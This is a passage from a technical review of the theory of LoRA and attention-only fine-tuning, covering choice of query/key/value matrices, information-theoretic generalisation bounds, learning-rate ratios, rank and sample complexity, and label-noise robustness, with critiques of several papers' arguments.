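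*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same quantity, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$, for a model whose queries, keys and values are all trained on deliberately perturbed inputs. Overfitting there is benign if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least of constant order and the perturbations are small compared with the signal.

The evidence on how wrong labels affect prompts in large pretrained models is empirical. *NLPrompt* (2024) cites earlier work on models that link images and text, which found that trained prompts tolerate wrong labels better than adapters, small trained layers inserted into a frozen network. It also reports that prompts tolerate wrong labels even better when trained with mean absolute error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss. The gradient of the absolute error is close to zero when the model assigns the given label a very low probability,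 so such examples have little effect on the prompt.

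## Training only the query, key and value matrices

Attention-only training changes the query, key and value matrices, which prompt training leaves fixed. Anyone who uses LoRA for it must choose which of the three to adapt. Hu and colleagues usually chose the query and value matrices. Yao and colleagues tried to explain why that choice works, with one argument about generalisation and another about training speed.

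### What each matrix contributes

They put LoRA corrections on one, two or all three matrices in every layer of RoBERTa-base and of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, and kept the feed-forward blocks frozen. Besides MNLI, the tasks were QQP (do two questions mean the same?), QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) and SST-2 (is a film review positive?). The test accuracies at rank 8, averaged over three runs, were:

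| Matrices with LoRA | MNLI, Llama | QQP, Llama | MNLI, RoBERTa | QQP, RoBERTa | QNLI, RoBERTa | SST-2, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 66.0% | 84.5% | 73.3% | 80.6% | 84.1% | 90.6% |
| Queries | 80.2% | 86.4% | 74.9% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 91.4% |
| Values | 86.2% | 86.5% | 80.9% | 82.8% | 87.5% | 91.8% |
| Queries and keys | 81.4% | 86.6% | 77.8% | 82.3% | 86.6% | 91.5% |
| Keys and values | – | – | 82.1% | 84.0% | 88.7% | 92.0% |
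| Queries and values | 87.1% | 87.4% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| All three | 87.1% | 87.4% | 82.7% | 84.4% | 89.5% | 92.2% |

Training the values alone beats training the queries and keys together in every column but one. This may be because softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the values, so if $W_v$ stays frozen, training the queries and keys can only change how the old values are averaged.

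Yao and colleagues argued for training either the queries or the keys, but not both, because changing one can have much the same effect on the attention scores as changing the other. The near-equal results for training keys and values and for training queries and values support them. But this does not explain why training queries alone did 14 points better than training keys alone on MNLI with Llama. The smaller size of the key matrix in that model, where four query heads share one set of keys, does not seem to explain the gap either, because the value matrix is just as small and did best of all.

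Yao and colleagues concluded that training only the query and value matrices gives results comparable to, or better than, training the key matrices as well. With Llama the two choices tied. With RoBERTa, across four tasks and ranks 4, 8 and 16, training all three matrices scored higher in nine of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and scored 0.1 points lower in one. The largest lead was 0.8 points, so leaving out the keys slightly lowered the smaller model's scores.

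### A bound that counts trained bits

Yao and colleagues argue that training fewer parameters helps generalisation because it leaves less room to fit noise. They base this on a theorem from Xu and Raginsky's *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017). Let $S$ be the training sample of $N$ examples and $W$ the weights that training produces from it. The mutual information $I(S;W)$ measures how much the weights reveal about the sample. If training ignores the data, both $I(S;W)$ and the average generalisation gap are zero.

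The theorem makes this quantitative. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. For weights chosen without looking at the sample, the average of $N$ independent losses then strays from its expected value no more than a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt N$ would, where $\sigma = \tfrac12$. A standard inequality from information theory turns this into a statement about weights that do depend on the sample. For every number $\lambda$,

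$$I(S;W) \;\ge\; \lambda\cdot\text{gap} - \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2N},$$

where "gap" is the generalisation gap averaged over random samples. The right-hand side is largest at $\lambda = N\cdot\text{gap}/\sigma^2$, and putting that in gives

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(S;W)}{N}} .$$

Weights stored in $B$ bits can take at most $2^B$ different values, so their mutual information with the training data is at most $B$ bits, or $B\ln 2$ in the natural units of the theorem. The argument requires finite storage. If training is deterministic and the weights and data are continuous, the mutual information is infinite and the generalisation bound gives no guarantee, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains.

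A rank-$r$ LoRA correction to a $d\times d$ matrix has $2dr$ parameters. With $q$ bits for each parameter, $L$ layers and $k$ of the three matrix types trained, $B = 2kdrqL$ and

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{4\ln 2\; k\,d\,r\,q\,L}{N}} .$$

Dropping the keys lowers $k$ from 3 to 2, which multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{2/3}\approx 0.82$. Yao and colleagues left out the factor $\ln 2$, so their bound is still true but about 20 per cent larger than necessary. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, had already published the bound with that factor for a different method. They froze LoRA's $A$ at random values and trained only $B$, which halves the number of bits. They also proposed using the saved bits to double the rank.

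RoBERTa-base has 12 layers of width 768, and MNLI has 392,702 training examples. At rank 8 and 16 bits per parameter, the corrections to queries and values contain 4.7 million bits, or 12 per training example. Including the keys raises this to 7.1 million bits, or 18 per example. The bounds on the generalisation gap are then 2.04 and 2.50 (2.45 and 3.00 without the $\ln 2$). The gap can't exceed 1 for a loss between 0 and 1, so all of these bounds hold trivially. For queries and values, the bound would fall below 1 at about 1.6 million examples and reach 0.05 at about 650 million.

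These figures also leave out the classification head, which Yao and colleagues seem to have trained as well. At 16 bits each, its 0.59 million parameters take 9.5 million bits, twice as many as the corrections to queries and values. Counting the head raises the bounds to about 3.5 without the keys and 3.8 with them, so dropping the keys shrinks the bound by only 7 per cent.

The ratio compares two upper bounds. Freezing the keys lowers the bound as much as having 50 per cent more examples would, but the true gap may not shrink at all, since both bounds may be far above it. The ratio also can't be used to choose which matrix to freeze, because freezing the values instead of the keys saves just as many bits. On MNLI, however, freezing the values instead lowers accuracy from 82.7 to 77.8 per cent for RoBERTa and from 87.1 to 81.4 per cent for Llama.

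The bound does not consistently favour training only queries and values either. Rank 4 on all three matrices uses a quarter fewer parameters than rank 8 on queries and values, so its bound is smaller, and on MNLI with RoBERTa it was also more accurate (82.8 against 82.0 per cent). Test accuracy also depends on how well each choice can fit the task, so these figures do not measure the generalisation gap alone. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) adds that the bound for a frozen $A$ only covers the average over random draws of the data and of $A$, so a single training run can do worse.

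### Fewer bits than the parameters suggest

The estimate of 16 bits per parameter is the weakest part of the calculation. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed trained LoRA adapters and looked for the smallest file that kept 90 per cent of the improvement in held-out loss. An adapter trained on mathematics problems needed 0.41 bits per value with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.03 bits with a version of that model already specialised in mathematics. They got below one bit per value by deleting some rank directions.

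If the RoBERTa corrections compressed as well, the bound of 2.04 would drop to between 0.33 and 0.52. They may well not, because these compression rates come from much bigger models and another task, and the bound would then apply only to the compressed adapter. Still, the rates suggest that the parameter count overstates the information in an adapter by a factor of 16 to 39. The number of bits needed also differs between models trained on the same data, which a parameter count cannot reflect.

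In one experiment, David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems paired with worked explanations from other problems, and its accuracy on the test set GSM8K fell from 77.6 to 23.7 per cent. Heavily compressing the same adapter raised accuracy to 82.9 per cent. Compression also shrinks the update, and scaling down a rank-1 version of the update recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the lower bit count explains only part of the gain. The researchers corrupted the data deliberately and left open whether ordinary training errors behave the same way.

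A bound of this form can be informative with extreme compression. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion weights by rewarding answers that a program could check. Their bound has the same leading term, $\sqrt{B\ln 2/(2N)}$, and holds with 95 per cent probability for the trained model itself instead of on average.

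They trained a teacher with rank-64 LoRA, then a student to imitate it. The student's adapter replaces $A$ and $B$ with a vector of 16 trained numbers that multiply fixed random matrices, and they rounded each number to one of five levels. On average, the student's adapter compressed to a file 14,796 times smaller than the teacher's, and the student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded that of the original model by 9 to 51 per cent. With an ordinary LoRA adapter, even one of rank 1, the bound for the same model was empty at every level of rounding.

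### Which matrix should learn faster

Yao and colleagues' second claim is that the value matrix needs a larger learning rate than the query and key matrices. One argument assumes that all three matrices start close to zero. The gradient for $W_q$ contains $W_k$ as a factor and the gradient for $W_k$ contains $W_q$, so both gradients are tiny, whereas the gradient for $W_v$ contains the attention weights, which add up to one. $W_v$ therefore learns first. Since the gradients for $W_q$ and $W_k$ also contain $W_v$, a larger learning rate for $W_v$ might help them start learning sooner. This argument applies to training from scratch, but in fine-tuning all three matrices start at pretrained values that are not close to zero.

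Their other argument uses a toy model that Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) had analysed in *LoRA+*. Let $f(x) = b\,(a\cdot x)$, where $x$ and $a$ have $n$ entries, $b$ is a single number, and the target $y$ is what remains after subtracting the pretrained prediction. Write $U = f(x) - y$ for the error and $s = a\cdot x$. The gradients of $\tfrac12U^2$ are $Ub\,x$ for $a$ and $Us$ for $b$, and one step with learning rates $\eta_a$ and $\eta_b$ changes the prediction by

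$$\Delta f = -\eta_a\lVert x\rVert^2 b^2\,U \;-\; \eta_b\, s^2\,U \;+\; \eta_a\eta_b\lVert x\rVert^2\, s\,b\,U^2 .$$

The first term comes from moving $a$, the second from moving $b$, and the third from moving both. If the entries of $x$ have size about 1, then $\lVert x\rVert^2\approx n$, and this factor appears in the first term because all $n$ entries of $a$ move together. Both parts of the model learn at a useful speed only if $\eta_a n b^2$, $\eta_b s^2$ and the prediction $bs$ all stay of order 1 as $n$ grows. Multiplying the first two conditions and using the third gives $\eta_a\eta_b \approx 1/n$. Training usually starts with $b=0$ and a random $a$ scaled so that $s\approx1$, which gives $\eta_b\approx 1$ and $\eta_a\approx 1/n$.

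Take $n = 768$, $s = 1$ and $y = 1$. With equal rates, moving $a$ and moving $b$ contribute equally at the second step if both rates are $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.036$, and each then removes only 3.6 per cent of the remaining error. With $\eta_b = 0.5$ and $\eta_a = 1/768$, moving $a$ removes 25 per cent of it and moving $b$ removes 50 per cent.

Both papers use the same mathematics, but $a$ and $b$ mean different things in each. For Hayou and co-authors, they are the two LoRA factors of one weight matrix, and they conclude that $B$ should learn faster than $A$. Yao and colleagues started from a prefix, whose keys determine the attention and whose values supply the content. After they replaced the softmax with a linear function, $a$ stood for the queries and keys and $b$ for the values.

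That step is hard to justify for LoRA on real attention matrices. The matrix $W_v$ multiplies token vectors with $n$ entries, as $a$ does in the toy model, and its correction has its own $A$ and $B$. The best ratio of the two rates also grows in proportion to the width in the toy model, and the width is 768 for RoBERTa-base. But in their experiments, Yao and colleagues found the best ratios between about 2 and 16. They noted that the theory does not determine the constants, which depend on the task and the architecture.

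The evidence for giving the values a larger learning rate than the queries and keys is therefore mainly experimental. Yao and colleagues tried a grid of learning rates for LoRA on RoBERTa and Llama, and test accuracy was highest where the values had the larger rate. However, 26 of the 36 combinations in the RoBERTa grid gave the values the larger rate, while four used equal rates and six gave the queries and keys the larger rate.

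On smaller tasks the learning rate mattered much more than the choice of matrices. On RTE, a small set of entailment problems, rank-8 LoRA on all three matrices reached 70.8 per cent with equal learning rates and 76.1 per cent when the value matrix had eight times the learning rate of the others. Keeping the faster value rate but no longer training the keys also gave 76.1 per cent. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, the same three setups reached 85.0, 88.5 and 89.0 per cent. The paper mainly compares training queries and values with a faster value rate against training all three matrices with equal rates, so the gains it attributes to the choice of matrices come mostly from the learning rate.

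Results for larger models were mixed. With equal learning rates, Mistral-7B, another open language model, scored 87.8 per cent on MNLI when all three matrices were trained and 88.9 per cent when only queries and values were. On RTE, training all three did better, with 81.3 per cent against 80.5. After training on 10,000 mathematics problems, Llama solved 57.7 per cent of GSM8K with all three matrices and equal learning rates. With only queries and values, it solved 59.2 per cent when the learning rate for values was twice that for queries, and 58.2 per cent when it was four times as high.

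Too large a value rate can also wreck a model. The following RoBERTa runs trained complete matrices, except in the last row:

| What was trained | Value rate ÷ query rate | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete queries, keys and values | 1 | 86.7% | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| Complete queries and values | 2 | 62.0% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| Complete queries and values | 4 | 35.4% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
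| Complete queries and values | 8 | 35.4% | 50.5% | 84.8% |
| Rank-8 LoRA on queries and values | 8 | 86.9% | 92.3% | 93.5% |

MNLI has three possible answers and QNLI two, so accuracies of 35.4 and 50.5 per cent are about what guessing gives. The LoRA run kept its accuracy at the same ratio that made training the complete matrices fail, so a ratio that works for one method can fail for the other.

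Yao and colleagues labelled the runs that trained complete matrices "full fine-tune", but the run that trained the query, key and value matrices together updated only 21.85 million parameters, those of the three matrices and the head. When LoRA outperforms this run, as it did on MRPC by 90.0 to 84.6 per cent, it is therefore outperforming attention-only training, not training of the whole model.

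Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, studied the opposite choice. They analysed a one-layer model that predicts the next token on synthetic data with $M$ classes, each with $b$ distinctive tokens. Training from zero then reduces to two numbers: $\mu_{OV}$, the strength with which the output reads the attended tokens, and $\mu_{QK}$, the strength with which attention favours the distinctive ones. Let $\alpha$ be the share of attention on distinctive tokens and $\rho$ the query–key learning rate divided by the output–value rate. Dividing one equation of motion by the other gives

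$$\frac{d\mu_{QK}}{d\mu_{OV}} = \rho\,\frac{M-1}{Mb}\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{OV} .$$

While attention is still spread out, $\mu_{QK}$ therefore grows like $\rho\,\mu_{OV}^2$. The loss reaches zero whether $\rho$ is small or large. With a small $\rho$, the output becomes strong enough to remove the loss before attention has changed much. With a large $\rho$, attention has concentrated on the distinctive tokens by the time the loss is gone.

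In experiments with small models, test scores rose slightly when the queries and keys were set to learn 20 to 100 times faster than the other parameters. Scores went from 56.1 to 56.9 on the question-answering set SQuAD and from 92.4 to 93.4 per cent on subject–verb agreement. On SQuAD, the proportion of examples in which most of the attention fell on the relevant tokens rose from 13 to 43 per cent.

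These models did not start from a large pretrained model, so the results do not refute the advice of Yao and colleagues, but they do suggest another way to interpret it. When the value matrices learn quickly, the model can fit the task while the pretrained attention patterns barely change. This helps when those patterns already suit the task, as they may for sentence classification. A task that needs a new pattern, such as the reversed sorting of digits, would call for the query and key matrices to learn faster.

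### Why a change of rank 2 can be enough

The bit count depends on the rank as well as the choice of matrices, so it matters how large a rank a task needs. *Learning on Transformers is Provable Low-Rank and Sparse* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives this rank for a one-layer transformer by finding the direction in which training moves each matrix.

The layer has one attention head followed by a feed-forward block. With the tokens as the columns of $X$, its output is

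$$F(X) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal S} u_l^\top\,\max\!\big(0,\; W_1W_v X\,\mathrm{softmax}(X^\top W_k^\top W_q x_l)\big),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of positions that the classifier reads. Stochastic gradient descent trains $W_q$, $W_k$, $W_v$ and $W_1$. Only the output weights $u_l$ stay frozen at random values. The three attention matrices start with the same small number $\delta \le 0.2$ along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so at first each token attends slightly more to tokens like itself.

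Each token is a noisy copy of one of $M$ perpendicular patterns $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_M$ of unit length. The label is $+1$ if more tokens show $\mu_1$ than $\mu_2$, and $-1$ if fewer do. The other $M-2$ patterns do not affect the label. Let $\alpha_*$ be the average share of tokens that show whichever of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ is more common.

Under conditions that guarantee zero test loss, which Li and colleagues took from an earlier analysis, training converges after

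$$T = \Theta\!\left(\eta^{-3/5}\,\alpha_*^{-1}\right)$$

steps of size $\eta$, where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. Halving the share of relevant tokens doubles the number of steps, and halving the step size multiplies it by about 1.5. The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily small steps in a fixed network. The product $\eta T$, which limits how far the weights can travel, would then shrink to zero, and the weights would barely leave their starting point.

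The theorem then describes the update $\Delta W = W^{(T)} - W^{(0)}$ by what it does to each pattern:

- For queries and keys, the update maps $\mu_1$ to a vector with a component along $\mu_1$ of order at least $\sqrt{\log T}$ and at most order $1/(MT)$ along any other pattern. The same holds for $\mu_2$.
- An irrelevant pattern goes to a positive mixture of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ with a size of order 1, plus components of at most order $1/M$ along the other irrelevant patterns.
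- The value update likewise has its large components, of order 1, on the two label patterns.

The queries of all tokens thus align more closely with the tokens that matter for the label. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so scores on relevant tokens grow at least like $\sqrt{\log T}\cdot\sqrt{\log T} = \log T$, the same slow growth as in the analyses of long training.

The rank is low because a matrix that sends every input close to the plane spanned by $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ is close to a matrix of rank 2. Li and colleagues identified this rank with the number of patterns that determine the label. Their proof covers two such patterns. It bounds each component separately but does not bound the total error of the rank-2 approximation.

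Their simulation addresses that gap for one case, with 20 patterns in 20 dimensions and 200 feed-forward neurons. They trained the model, then replaced the update of each trained matrix with its best approximation of rank 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20, where rank 20 is the complete update. From rank 2 upwards, the test loss and the attention on relevant tokens stayed close to those of the model with complete updates. At rank 1, both were clearly worse. After 30 training steps, the first two singular values of the key matrix's update were at least ten times as large as the others.

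The accuracies Yao and colleagues reported fit this picture at the ranks they tested. Rank hardly mattered: with all three matrices trained, RoBERTa scored 82.8, 82.7 and 82.8 per cent on MNLI at ranks 4, 8 and 16. They did not try ranks 1 and 2, where rank might start to limit accuracy. If rank 2 were enough, the number of bits would fall to a quarter and the bound would fall from 2.04 to 1.02, which is still too large to be useful.

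The theorem assumes that the feed-forward weights $W_1$ are trained too, so it does not cover attention-only training. In the simulation, about 60 per cent of the neurons in $W_1$ grew large. Removing some of these raised the test error, but removing the small 40 per cent did not. The model therefore relied partly on its feed-forward block, and the analysis does not show whether training only the attention matrices could have been enough. The near-diagonal initialisation is also much simpler than a pretrained model, where the change a task requires depends on what the model has already learned.

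Finding the two important directions is harder with LoRA than in the truncation experiment. Li and colleagues trained complete matrices and compressed the result afterwards, whereas LoRA trains only $A$ and $B$ from the start. Its first step depends on the gradient only through the gradient's projection by the random matrix $A$. On average, $r$ random directions out of $d$ capture a fraction $r/d$ of the squared length of any given vector, which is 10 per cent for rank 2 in the simulation's 20 dimensions and about 1 per cent for rank 8 in RoBERTa-base. Training then has to turn $A$ towards the right directions, and Li and colleagues left the analysis of that process to future work.

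## How many examples a low-rank update needs

A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 LoRA correction to it trains 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer. Whether it also needs 128 times fewer examples depends mainly on the change the task requires. The bit count of Yao and colleagues does not determine this, because it bounds only the generalisation gap and not the error of the best rank-16 correction.

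### When fewer parameters mean fewer examples

Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, studied LoRA through a linear problem known as trace regression. Each input is a $d\times d$ matrix $X$ of independent standard normal numbers, and its label is

$$y = \sum_{i,j} X_{ij}C_{ij} + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2,$$

where $C$ is the change to the weights that the task requires. With half the squared error as the loss, an estimate $\hat C$ has an expected loss of $\tfrac12\lVert\hat C - C\rVert^2$ above the minimum, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

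Least squares on all $d^2$ entries plays the part of full fine-tuning here. Its excess loss is $\tfrac12\sigma^2 d^2/(n-d^2-1)$ for $n$ examples, or close to $\tfrac12\sigma^2d^2/n$ when $n$ is large. If $C$ has rank $r$ and its singular values stand well clear of the noise, the best rank-$r$ fit has an excess loss of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\cdot\frac{r(2d-r)}{n}.$$

The factors $A$ and $B$ have $2dr$ entries, but $r^2$ of these are redundant, because multiplying $B$ by an invertible $r\times r$ matrix and $A$ by its inverse leaves $BA$ unchanged. For $d=4{,}096$ and $r=16$, reaching an excess loss of $0.005\sigma^2$ takes about 1.7 billion examples with the full matrix and 13 million with the low-rank fit, again a factor of 128.

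The argument fails when $C$ has a higher rank than the correction. According to Arunan J, Zeng and Lee showed that rank-$r$ LoRA can represent any change of rank at most $r$. For a change of higher rank, the closest rank-$r$ matrix keeps only the $r$ largest singular values, so the excess loss is at least $\tfrac12\sum_{i>r}s_i^2$ however much data is used, where $s_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value.

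When $d=512$, $\sigma=1$ and the change has eight nonzero singular values, all equal to 1, the untrained model has an excess loss of 4. A rank-4 correction can remove at most half of this loss, and unregularised least squares on the full matrix achieves a lower loss than that correction once there are more than about 330,000 examples. A rank-8 correction reduces the excess loss to about 0.04 with 100,000 examples, which are too few to determine the full matrix's 262,144 entries.

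### Bounds on the gap with one random factor

Trace regression has a single layer and a known input distribution. In *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, Kratsios and colleagues allow any depth and any data distribution, but their networks have no attention and one of LoRA's two factors stays fixed at its random starting values. With high probability, the largest generalisation gap among all models the adapter can reach is at most of order $\sqrt{r/n}$, ignoring logarithms. Doubling the rank therefore doubles the number of examples needed to keep the bound the same.

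The proof covers the possible values of the trained factor with a grid. If the factor has $q$ entries, about $N = (c/\epsilon)^q$ grid models are enough for every reachable model to be within $\epsilon$ of one of them. The average loss of one fixed model on $n$ examples differs from its expected value by about $1/\sqrt n$. The largest deviation among all the grid models rises to about $\sqrt{\log N/n} = \sqrt{q\log(c/\epsilon)/n}$.

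For depth $T$, width $W$, and inputs and outputs of size $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$, the count is $q = r(W(T-1)+d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$, so the short form $\sqrt{r/n}$ omits the network's size. With the constants included, the main term is $24\sqrt{qA/n}$, where $A$ grows with the depth and the logarithm of the weights' size. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative unless $n$ exceeds $576\,qA$. With depth 12, a width of 768 throughout and rank 8, this requires more than about 46 million examples even if $A$ is only 1.

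Kratsios and colleagues also argued that freezing one factor helps generalisation. The change $BA$ is linear in one factor when the other is fixed, but quadratic when both are trained, so the same small step can alter the model more. But if the entries of both factors are bounded, this sensitivity affects the generalisation bound only logarithmically. Training both factors then loosens the bound mainly by doubling $q$, and doubling the rank with one factor frozen also doubles $q$.

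A second theorem, presented as a matching lower bound, matches the upper bound only in its dependence on the number of examples $n$. In its example, the label is always 0 and the model returns its input, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the loss is too. The average loss over $n$ examples typically differs from the expected loss of one half by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and no theorem can guarantee a smaller gap for this model. The example uses one fixed predictor and would work even if nothing were trained, so it gives no evidence that a higher rank needs more data.

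The theorem and its proof also contain slips. The theorem as printed guarantees only a gap above $1/n$, which is weaker than the example supports. The proof builds the predictor with a right inverse of the random factor, which does not exist because the factor has more rows than columns. Starting from a pretrained network that already returns its input avoids this second problem.

Kratsios and colleagues tested the trend by applying LoRA to CLIP, a model that links images and text, on several image classification tasks. The gap generally widened with the rank, though more slowly than the square-root rate in the bound.

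### Why the excess loss can shrink faster

Arunan J proved an upper bound of order $rd\log n/n$ on the excess loss when the target change has rank at most $r$. For large $n$ this is much smaller than $\sqrt{rd/n}$, but that rate is for the generalisation gap, which concerns a single model. The excess loss compares two models on the same examples, so much of the chance variation cancels.

The main assumption is that a model at distance $\delta$ from the best one has an excess loss of about $\delta^2$. The losses of the two models on a single example then differ by about $\delta$. Their average difference on $n$ examples fluctuates by about $\delta/\sqrt n$, or by up to $\delta\sqrt{rd/n}$ when training can search through all rank-$r$ changes. Training prefers the worse model only if this fluctuation outweighs the true difference:

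$$\delta^2 \lesssim \delta\sqrt{\frac{rd}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta^2 \lesssim \frac{rd}{n}.$$

If the loss is flat around the best model, this argument fails and only the slower rate remains. The formal proof also gives no usable sample sizes, because its leading constant is 55,296 when all the other quantities equal 1. One step of the proof treats every point on the line between a rank-$r$ change and the target as having rank at most $r$. Such a point can have rank up to $2r$, but in the linear problem this affects only the constant.

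The lower bound has a more serious error. Under the printed bound, every method that may return a change of rank up to $r$ has a worst-case excess loss of at least a constant times $rd/n$, even if the target's rank $r^*$ is smaller than $r$. But for a rank-1 target and $r=256$, such a method can fit a rank-1 change, and the upper bound then gives an excess loss of order $d\log n/n$. For large $d$ and $r$, the two bounds cannot both hold.

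The proof explains the discrepancy. It constructs a list of about $e^{c\,rd}$ targets, for a small constant $c$, spaced about $\delta$ apart. Each example gives at most about $\delta^2/\sigma^2$ of information about which target is the true one, and identifying it takes about $rd$ in total, so no method can succeed until $n\delta^2/\sigma^2$ is of order $rd$. The targets on the list have rank $r$, not $r^*$, so the rank in the lower bound is the target's, and the bound is of order $r^*d/n$. Arunan J uses this version in a later theorem of the same paper.

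### What unnecessary rank costs

The corrected bound doesn't determine how much a rank above $r^*$ hurts a particular method. For the plain best fit with $n$ far above $d^2$, using twice the necessary rank triples the squared error, as long as both ranks are small compared with $d$. With this many examples, least squares recovers $C$ plus a matrix of independent errors, and the rank-$r$ fit keeps the $r$ largest singular values of the sum. Each necessary rank contributes about $2d\sigma^2/n$ to the squared error, while each unnecessary one contributes about $4d\sigma^2/n$, because the fit picks the directions in which the errors are largest. Arunan J found that the excess loss grows in proportion to $r$ and concluded that doubling the rank beyond $r^*$ doubles it, which is the right order but too small a factor.

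Adding the sum of the update's singular values to the training loss avoids this problem. With a suitable weight, this penalty shrinks the small singular values to zero, and the excess loss is then of order $r^*d/n$ whatever rank the method allows. The penalised fit is over all $d\times d$ matrices, so it is a form of full fine-tuning, yet it has the same rate as LoRA. In this problem, fewer examples are needed because the target has low rank, and restricting the trained parameters is only one way to exploit that. Penalising the squared weights of $A$ and $B$ is equivalent, because the smallest value of $\tfrac12(\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2)$ among all factorisations of a matrix equals the sum of its singular values.

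In a simulation with $d=64$, $r^*=4$ and 2,000 examples, the excess loss without the penalty was 0.334 at rank 4, 0.539 at rank 6 and 1.831 at rank 32. With the penalty it stayed at 0.265 from rank 4 upwards. No training would have given 0.5, so the unpenalised method did worse than that from rank 6 upwards. However, that method averaged $y_iX_i$ over the examples and truncated the result, which adds errors that a true least-squares fit does not have.

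Arunan J also ran LoRA on RoBERTa-base and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with 500 training examples and no weight decay. The validation losses, averaged over seven runs, were:

| Rank | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, MRPC | RoBERTa, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.403 | 0.601 | 0.440 |
| 8 | 0.385 | 0.584 | 0.326 |
| 32 | 0.400 | 0.574 | 0.271 |
| 64 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.319 |
| 128 | 0.519 | 0.637 | 0.642 |

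The loss rises at high rank in all three columns, although on MRPC the rise could be due to chance. The rise is hard to attribute to the predicted penalty for extra rank, because rank-1 LoRA on RoBERTa already trains 36,864 parameters on 500 examples, and the loss kept falling until rank 32, which trains 1.2 million.

RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 90.0 to 64.8 per cent at rank 128, but this may be due to unstable training rather than overfitting. All ranks had the same learning rate and the same scale $\alpha/r=1$. LoRA's first gradient step contains the factor $A^\top A$, which grows with the rank, so the high-rank runs took larger steps. The validation loss alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

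### Wrong labels

Fine-tuning data usually contains some mistakes, and Steele (2026) argued in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* that a low rank limits the damage. Steele's first argument is that a rank-$r$ change to a $d\times k$ matrix has $r(d+k-r)$ free parameters, so if there are more examples than that, it cannot fit some sets of real-valued labels exactly.

This leaves open whether the wrong labels in a given dataset are among those that cannot be fitted. Classification also doesn't require an exact fit, so the number of parameters need not limit which labels a model can fit. For example, the function $\sin(\theta x)$ has one parameter and can produce every pattern of signs on suitably chosen inputs.

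Steele's training method, which builds on this idea, works better than the count would suggest. It trains one adapter of rank 4 and one of rank 16, and flags the examples on which the larger adapter has a much lower loss. In theory, the number of wrong labels must be well above the small adapter's capacity and well below the large one's. With 30 per cent noise, the 120,000 training examples of AG News include 36,000 wrong labels. The capacities are 6,128 and 24,320 if we count one matrix of DistilBERT, or 73,536 and 291,840 if we count all twelve adapted matrices. Both ranges exclude 36,000, so the condition is not met either way. The method still found 91.1 per cent of the wrong labels, and 91.1 per cent of the examples it flagged had wrong labels.

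Steele's second argument is about the best rank when the target has no exact rank. Suppose that the floor shrinks like $r^{-2a}$ as the rank grows, and let $\eta$ be the share of wrong labels. Leaving out constants, the test error is

$$r^{-2a} + (1+\eta)\frac{rd}{n}, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad r \propto \left(\frac{n}{d(1+\eta)}\right)^{1/(2a+1)}.$$

For $a=1$, the best rank doubles when there are eight times as many examples and falls by 11 per cent when 40 per cent of the labels are wrong. Steele trained at ranks 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 with 30 per cent noise and found the best rank near 8. These ranks are too far apart to show a shift of 11 per cent.

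The formula probably understates how much label noise lowers the best rank. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, random flips at rate $\eta$ shrink the average label of an input from $\pm1$ to $\pm(1-2\eta)$. At 40 per cent noise the signal is a fifth of its original size, and the floor, which depends on the signal's square, is 25 times smaller relative to the sampling error. Including this factor in the formula lowers the best rank by about 70 per cent instead of 11. This supports the advice to use a lower rank on noisy data, but for a different reason.

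The third argument is that LoRA learns the correct labels first and starts to memorise the wrong ones after a time proportional to $\log(1/\eta)/s_r$, where $s_r$ is the $r$-th largest singular value of a matrix built from the gradients on correct examples. Steele concluded that a lower rank postpones memorisation, and in the experiments higher ranks did memorise sooner. But the formula implies that a higher rank postpones memorisation, because $s_r$ falls as the rank $r$ grows.

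None of the experiments compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same wrong labels. The most direct evidence that LoRA resists label noise is that, at higher noise levels, adapters of rank 2 and 4 stayed below 100 per cent training accuracy while ranks 32 and 64 came close to it. On AG News, the final model was no more accurate with the flagging method (91.46 per cent) than with plain LoRA training (91.53 per cent).

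### Exact learning curves with pretraining included

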